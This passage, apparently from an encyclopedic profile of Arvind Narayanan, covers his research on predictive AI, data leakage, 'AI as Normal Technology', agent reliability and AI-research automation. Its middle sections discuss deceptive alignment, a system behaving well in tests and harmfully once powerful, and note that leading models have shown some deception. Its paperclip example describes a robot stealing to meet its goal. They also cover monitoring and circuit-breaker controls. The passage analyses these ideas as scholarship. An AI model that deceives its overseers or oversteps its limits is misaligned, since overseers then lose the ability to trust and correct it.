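His opening example was software whose maker claimed it could assess job applicants' personalities from a 30-second video, using body language and speech patterns rather than what they said. Narayanan called it "an elaborate random number generator", but he based this on common sense and expert opinion and did not present a test of the product. His evidence about prediction in general was better, and most of it came from a competition he had helped design.

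### Predicting the lives of 4,242 families

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families and visited their homes over many years. By 2017 they had collected data on the children at age 15 but had not yet shared them with outsiders, so the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues could run a fair competition, the Fragile Families Challenge.

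*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the design and results. Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, and whether the family had suffered material hardship, been evicted, or had a caregiver who lost a job or took job training. Participants built their models using the outcomes for half of the families. The organizers held back some of the remaining outcomes to score the final predictions.

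They scored each prediction with a measure called R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y* is a family's actual outcome, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average among the families used to build the models. A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average for everyone scores 0. Narayanan said in his talk that most people expected scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

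Of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions, the best scored about 0.2 on material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 on each of the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means a model's typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than the error from always predicting the average.

The organizers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something similar. The best entries were only slightly better than this model, and many were worse. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The teams tended to miss the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes, such as the few that had been evicted. These are often the families that a welfare agency would most want to identify.

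Because so many teams tried different methods, the low scores are hard to blame on incompetence. But they cover only six outcomes in one study, and about 73 percent of the possible entries in the data were blank. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* explains that the scores are also hard to compare with one another, partly because some outcomes were much rarer than others. Among the families whose data was used to build the models, 6 percent had been evicted, while 21 percent had a caregiver who lost a job.

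The Challenge could not show why prediction failed. Sara McLanahan, who led the underlying study, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists are missing important variables, according to Princeton University's *Projecting the Outcomes of People's Lives with AI Isn't So Simple* (2020). Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues later interviewed 40 families to investigate the question in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024).

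Some evidence suggests that different data can help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. Those outcomes may be easier to predict than an eviction, which can follow from one unexpected event.

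### Simple formulas and complex software

Narayanan's talk also cited research on COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had found that COMPAS, which used 137 pieces of information about each person, was right about 65 percent of the time. A formula using only age and number of previous offenses was right 67 percent of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Narayanan added that the real accuracy was probably lower, because the data recorded arrests rather than crimes, so the software was partly predicting police behavior.

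Narayanan concluded from this evidence that AI is not substantially better at predicting social outcomes than a formula people can work out by hand from a few facts, a claim he called falsifiable. On his closing slide he went further, writing that AI "can't predict social outcomes". The evidence supports the first claim much better than the second. A formula that is right 67 percent of the time does predict something, and Narayanan's own notes mention research showing that simple formulas often outperform human experts. He recommended simple scoring rules, like the penalty points on a driver's license, because people can understand and challenge them. His argument was therefore mainly against complex and secret prediction software, and it leaves open whether a court or agency should use a simple formula.

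### The leakage study

In the fall of 2020 Narayanan and Salganik taught a course called Limits to Prediction. One of their students was Sayash Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer who became Narayanan's PhD student and his main collaborator on AI. In almost every field the class examined, attempts to predict social events had run into strong limits. Civil war seemed to be an exception, because several papers reported that AI predicted it far better than older statistical methods did.

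Narayanan and Kapoor found that those papers contained data leakage, an error in which researchers test a model on information it should not have had. A model should learn from one set of cases and face new ones in the test, as a student should not see the exam questions beforehand. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, identified eight ways this can go wrong:

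| Error | What happens |
|---|---|
| No separate test | Researchers test the model on the cases it learned from |
| Preparing all the data together | They fill gaps in the training cases using the test cases |
| Choosing variables from all the data | They keep variables partly because they work on the test cases |
| Duplicates | The same record appears in training and in the test |
| Giveaway variables | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
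| Using the future | A model learns from later events and predicts earlier ones |
| Related cases | Different samples from one patient appear in training and in the test |
| Unrepresentative test | Researchers leave borderline cases out of a test for autism |

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 earlier reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They considered this a minimum because most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. The total does not measure the share of all research affected by leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had already found errors.

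For civil wars, they examined the evidence directly and identified 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex AI models were better than logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method. Three of them filled in missing values improperly, and the fourth used variables that partly gave away the answer.

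Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the analyses. In three of the papers, the complex models no longer did better than logistic regression. In the fourth, their advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This is strong evidence that the four papers' main claims were wrong, but it does not rule out that better models or data could predict civil wars. Such wars are also so rare that predictions are difficult to test. One of the other papers reported a score of 0.85 on the same scale, but its test data included only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95.

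To prevent leakage, they proposed that researchers answer 21 questions about how they built and tested a model. The answers would give reviewers specific claims to challenge, though reviewers could verify them only if the researchers also shared their code and data.

### The newsletter, CITP and TIME

In 2022, Narayanan and Kapoor started the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, later renamed *AI as Normal Technology*, and drafted parts of their planned book in public. After ChatGPT appeared that November, they also used the newsletter to examine new claims about chatbots. Matsakis (2023) reports in *The Princeton researchers calling out 'AI snake oil'* that the two responded in July 2023 to a widely shared study that seemed to show ChatGPT getting worse.

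Narayanan became director of CITP that month. Salganik's term had ended in 2022, and the engineer Prateek Mittal had led the center for a year while Narayanan was on sabbatical. Princeton's announcement is dated June 2023, but Rouse must have written it in 2022, because it describes Mittal's year as still to come. Narayanan's Princeton biography still listed him as director in August 2026.

In September 2023, *TIME* included Narayanan and Kapoor in its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The American Bazaar reported that the magazine's editor, Sam Jacobs, described the list as a map of the "relationships and power centers" behind AI. Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 Artificial Intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) introduced the pair by citing their newsletter and forthcoming book.

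### The book's two verdicts

Princeton University Press published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. In it, they judged predictive AI separately from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They thought many uses of predictive AI did not work and perhaps never would. *A sneak peek into the book*, from the AI Snake Oil newsletter, gives examples including HireVue's software for assessing job applicants and two tools that claim to predict, respectively, which students will drop out of college and which children are at risk of maltreatment.

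Low accuracy was only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against predictive AI in *AI Snake Oil*, and more accurate models would not remove all of the problems they described. They also argued that a good prediction does not necessarily lead to a good decision, that secret systems encourage people to game them, and that organizations automate too much. They warned that developers may use data about one group to make predictions about another, and that predictive AI can worsen existing inequalities.

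Narayanan and Kapoor were more hopeful about generative AI. In an excerpt from the book, they called its progress "genuine and remarkable" but the product "still immature, unreliable, and prone to misuse". They were cautiously optimistic that it would improve people's lives in the long run. *Nature* chose the book as one of its ten best of 2024, according to Kapoor's website.

Their description of generative AI as immature is now out of date for much technical work. By 2025 the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and by late 2026 they could handle longer ones. This progress is weak evidence about predictive AI, because people can check such work as soon as it is done but can't check a prediction about someone's life until the events happen.

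## AI as normal technology and the testing of AI agents, 2024 to 2026

*AI Snake Oil* dealt mostly with products already in use. In their next large project, Narayanan and Kapoor turned to the coming decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. In it, they argued that AI is transformative in the way electricity was, that it will spread gradually, and that people can keep control of it. They opposed the view that AI will soon become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly everything, and may then escape human control.

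### From invention to wide use

Narayanan and Kapoor divided technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption occurs when a person or company decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organizing work. A laboratory breakthrough changes the economy only after the later stages, each of which takes time.

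Developers often need real-world experience to make a product work, and mistakes there have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved by driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much companies could expand each round of testing. Much of the knowledge inside organizations is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry.

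Adoption is slowest where errors can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had studied about 50 uses of predictive AI, such as forecasting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex software can fail in ways its developers do not notice. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, an example of the data leakage that Narayanan and Kapoor had found in published research.

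Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison was electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after redesigning their buildings around production lines and changing how they trained and organized workers. Software can reach millions of people in a day, but Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished this availability from actual use. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of work hours.

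One precedent cannot show how long AI will take, and the 2024 survey covered only the start of its adoption. But the journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects the pair's views on safety, agreed in 2026 that the US economy still looked as their theory would predict. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

### Why people would stay in control

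Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, with no fixed limit. They thought the danger came from giving AI systems power, which people can decline to do. Many safety researchers expect capable systems to gain power anyway, so they concentrate on alignment, or making a system act as its developers and users intend.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor saw only a limited role for alignment and for having a person approve every action. Requiring approval for everything wastes much of the benefit of automation, and the person tends to approve actions without checking them. They preferred methods from other kinds of engineering, such as auditing a system before using it, monitoring it while it runs, giving it access only to what its task requires, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. They predicted that such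 supervision would make up a growing share of human work, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against people's intentions, by far the most speculative risk they considered. They meant that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compared it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question.

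In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that nobody would give such a system that much power, because it would fail at smaller jobs first. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" stole them, its owner would shut it down.

This answer works well against a system that is obviously too literal, but less well against deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves properly during tests and harmfully once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that leading models had already shown some deception, but considered it an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch deception, and safeguards such as financial controls would remain even if these methods missed something. The argument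 therefore depends on detection improving as fast as deception does, which they expected but could not demonstrate.

### Two predictions

They also made two testable predictions. The first was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple software. The second was that AI would not outperform them at persuading others to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance plays such a large part in these tasks that people are already close to the best possible performance.

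The part about self-interest matters because participants in many persuasion experiments have little to lose. In some tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim, and in others they were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity. Success in such tests shows little about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

AI's achievements in 2026 do not settle either prediction. Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. A computer can check a proof, and luck does not affect whether it is correct, whereas unforeseen events can decide an election. To test the first prediction, researchers would have to compare AI with trained teams on the same future events.

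Skilled forecasters may not always be near the limit. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. That question was about technology, not geopolitics, so it falls outside Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They also left room for argument about any result, because they did not specify how large a lead would be meaningful.

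### The renamed newsletter

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the essay had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done. In September 2025 they therefore renamed their newsletter after it and shifted their focus from AI's present effects to its medium-term future. They planned to expand the essay into a book, to be finished in late 2026 and published in 2027.

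They also conceded that the word "normal" had confused readers. They had not meant that AI was mundane or its effects predictable, and noted that the effects of AI companions and of chatbots that flatter their users had surprised most observers. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

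Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reduced their thesis to the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it, so society has many chances to influence the outcome. They considered this a very weak claim, meaning that it assumes little, and thought it would remain true even if AI began improving itself.

### Accuracy and reliability

Narayanan's research group studies one possible cause of slow adoption, the gap between how AI agents perform in tests and how useful they are at work. AI agents use tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out tasks with many steps. The group's *AI Agents That Matter* (July 2024, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *at a glance*) criticized tests that rewarded accuracy and ignored cost. Kapoor, Narayanan and many others later introduced the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on a common set of tests.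 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covered it in *AI #139*.

In February 2026 Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan published research on reliability, which they distinguished from accuracy. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, explained that they had grouped 10 to 12 measures under four headings:

| Aspect of reliability | Question |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent succeed at the same task every time? |
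| Robustness | Does it still succeed if its surroundings change slightly? |
| Calibration | Can it tell whether it has done the task correctly? |
| Operational safety | When it fails, can people repair the damage? |

Two agents with 70 percent accuracy, for example, can differ greatly in reliability. One succeeds every time at seven tasks out of ten, so a company can safely give it those seven. The other fails at each task 30 percent of the time, so a company could not leave it unsupervised with any of the ten. If its failures are independent, it will complete the same task five times in a row only about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵).

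The researchers tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The exact gap depends on the measures and the two sets of tasks they chose, but it could plausibly explain why companies that rushed to automate work with agents ran into trouble. Narayanan concluded that an agent could, for now, have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running without human help.

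### Government powers and outside audits

Slow adoption offers little protection against criminals, who do not have to retrain a workforce before they use a new tool. Thompson argued that AI's dangers in cyberattacks and biology could justify "extraordinary" regulation, including bans on releasing some models. In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a reply by Kapoor and Narayanan, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accepted that attackers can skip the slow adoption process, but opposed extraordinary regulation.

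They considered a measure more extraordinary the more it addressed harms that had not yet occurred, restricted people who had not caused them, or bypassed normal lawmaking. Governments had accepted the high cost of controlling nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium that is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone could download were only months behind the best private ones. A government trying to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would therefore have to control ever more research and software.

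Kapoor and Narayanan wanted governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. That would include checking orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grid operators find their security flaws. As a precedent, they pointed to automated tools that found software vulnerabilities on a scale no person could match. These tools had been freely available for years and came to be used mainly for defense.

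They did not oppose every restriction. They thought voluntary testing before a model's release could give defenders time to prepare, and they described US export controls on chips as modest. They also admitted that the federal government had done little to build resilience. That lack of preparation weakens their case in the short term, because a few months' delay is more useful when hospitals and power grids are unprepared. They noted that both camps supported transparency and auditing but had seen no concrete federal action. In September 2026, CBS News reported Narayanan's call for outside safety audits.

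### The keynote and its condition

On July 9, 2026, Narayanan gave a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. "We're not AI skeptics," he said, comparing AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution. He called the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity made AI's future effects very different from its past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

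Narayanan did not expect the loop alone to have that effect. He treated becoming humanlike, transforming the economy and surpassing all humans as separate kinds of progress, none of which guarantees the others, although many people assume that self-improving AI would soon move from one to the next. He argued that a superintelligent system could not cure a disease through laboratory work alone if the treatment still needed clinical trials lasting 10 to 15 years. He applied the same reasoning to jobs. Coding had been only about a third of software engineers' work, and AI was not reducing the time they spent deciding what to build or taking responsibility for the result.

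"Recursive self-improvement" can also mean anything from software that tries many small changes to a model and keeps those that help, to AI that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. Researchers have used the first kind for years. Narayanan thought near-term self-improvement might greatly increase a model's speed and efficiency, because a computer can measure both. He doubted it would produce humanlike creativity, which nobody knows how to test well.

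### Can AI agents do AI research?

His group was already testing this through CRUX, a project introduced in April 2026 that gives agents long, messy tasks instead of standard test questions. In its first experiment, an agent built and published an iPhone app. The next experiment, on research, is described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), on which Narayanan is the last author. It gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

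One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was prepared for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a program for running agents. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

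They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators had given a median estimate of a 30 percent chance of a "weak accept" or better. Most of those who answered a question about technical obstacles had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, but the agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing equipment and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help.

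The two agents showed poor judgment. The agent working on personas set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. Both dropped their more ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

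The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed that some of the main researchers were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and that this view might have affected the design or interpretation. To check whether OpenClaw had caused the weaknesses, they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The model showed many of the same weaknesses, though it used up its budget in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

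The result is good evidence that those agents could not replace a researcher on an open-ended project. It is weaker evidence about the pace of AI development, since agents may speed it up considerably while people still choose the research questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged this.

### A faster pace at Anthropic

The evaluation organization METR examined that possibility at Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, it spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

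These estimates are uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

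METR's estimate is compatible with the research agents' failures. Much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where Narayanan had expected self-improvement to work, whereas Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could choose a promising direction and abandon a bad one. Salvaggio (2026) drew the same distinction in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adding that developers train models specifically on problems whose answers a computer can check. A doubling of pace is therefore not clearly the discontinuity that Narayanan described. But it makes his condition more pressing, and results from mid-2026 models may not hold for long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) mainly found that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

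### Critics on both sides

People who expect superintelligence soon read METR's result differently. *AI 2027*, a scenario whose lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, describes AI automating the building of better AI within a few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged METR's estimate several months ahead of that scenario. He wrote that a simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or new bottlenecks could appear.

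Narayanan and Kapoor had responded to the scenario's general approach in 2025. In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo had predicted AI's technical progress up to 2026 with what they called eerie accuracy. His predictions about its effects on society were much less accurate, as he conceded in a podcast with one of them. This difference supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that capabilities are a poor guide to social consequences, but it also gives them a reason to take his technical forecasts seriously.

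Dan Williams, who writes the newsletter *Conspicuous Cognition*, is closer to Narayanan's position and named him among the "responsible" skeptics. But he argued that these skeptics' best arguments cast doubt only on how fast and how far AI will go, not on its direction. In his view, people who expect superintelligence could still be right about everything, and governments should plan for that possibility. Narayanan already accepts much of this, since he expects AI to transform the economy over decades and thinks some AI self-improvement is achievable in the laboratory.

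The remaining disagreement is about what to do while nobody knows who is right. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that some measures, such as greater transparency, help in any case, but others reduce one set of risks while making another worse. For example, making powerful models widely available keeps a few companies from controlling the technology, but if superintelligence is possible and dangerous, it could also release that superintelligence.

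Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, objects to the thesis from the opposite direction. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, accepted that the pair were resisting exaggerated fears, but argued that calling AI normal presents it as the next step in inevitable progress and hides the corporate and military interests behind it. She also denied that AI now works as advertised. Her denial holds for some products, but it is hard to defend as a general claim, because AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis that same month.

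Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected the idea that technology determines its own course, and had listed inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power among the main dangers of normal AI. Watters's stronger objection is to their proposed response, better policy that they hope will help society adopt AI safely and share its benefits. She insists that people can also refuse AI.
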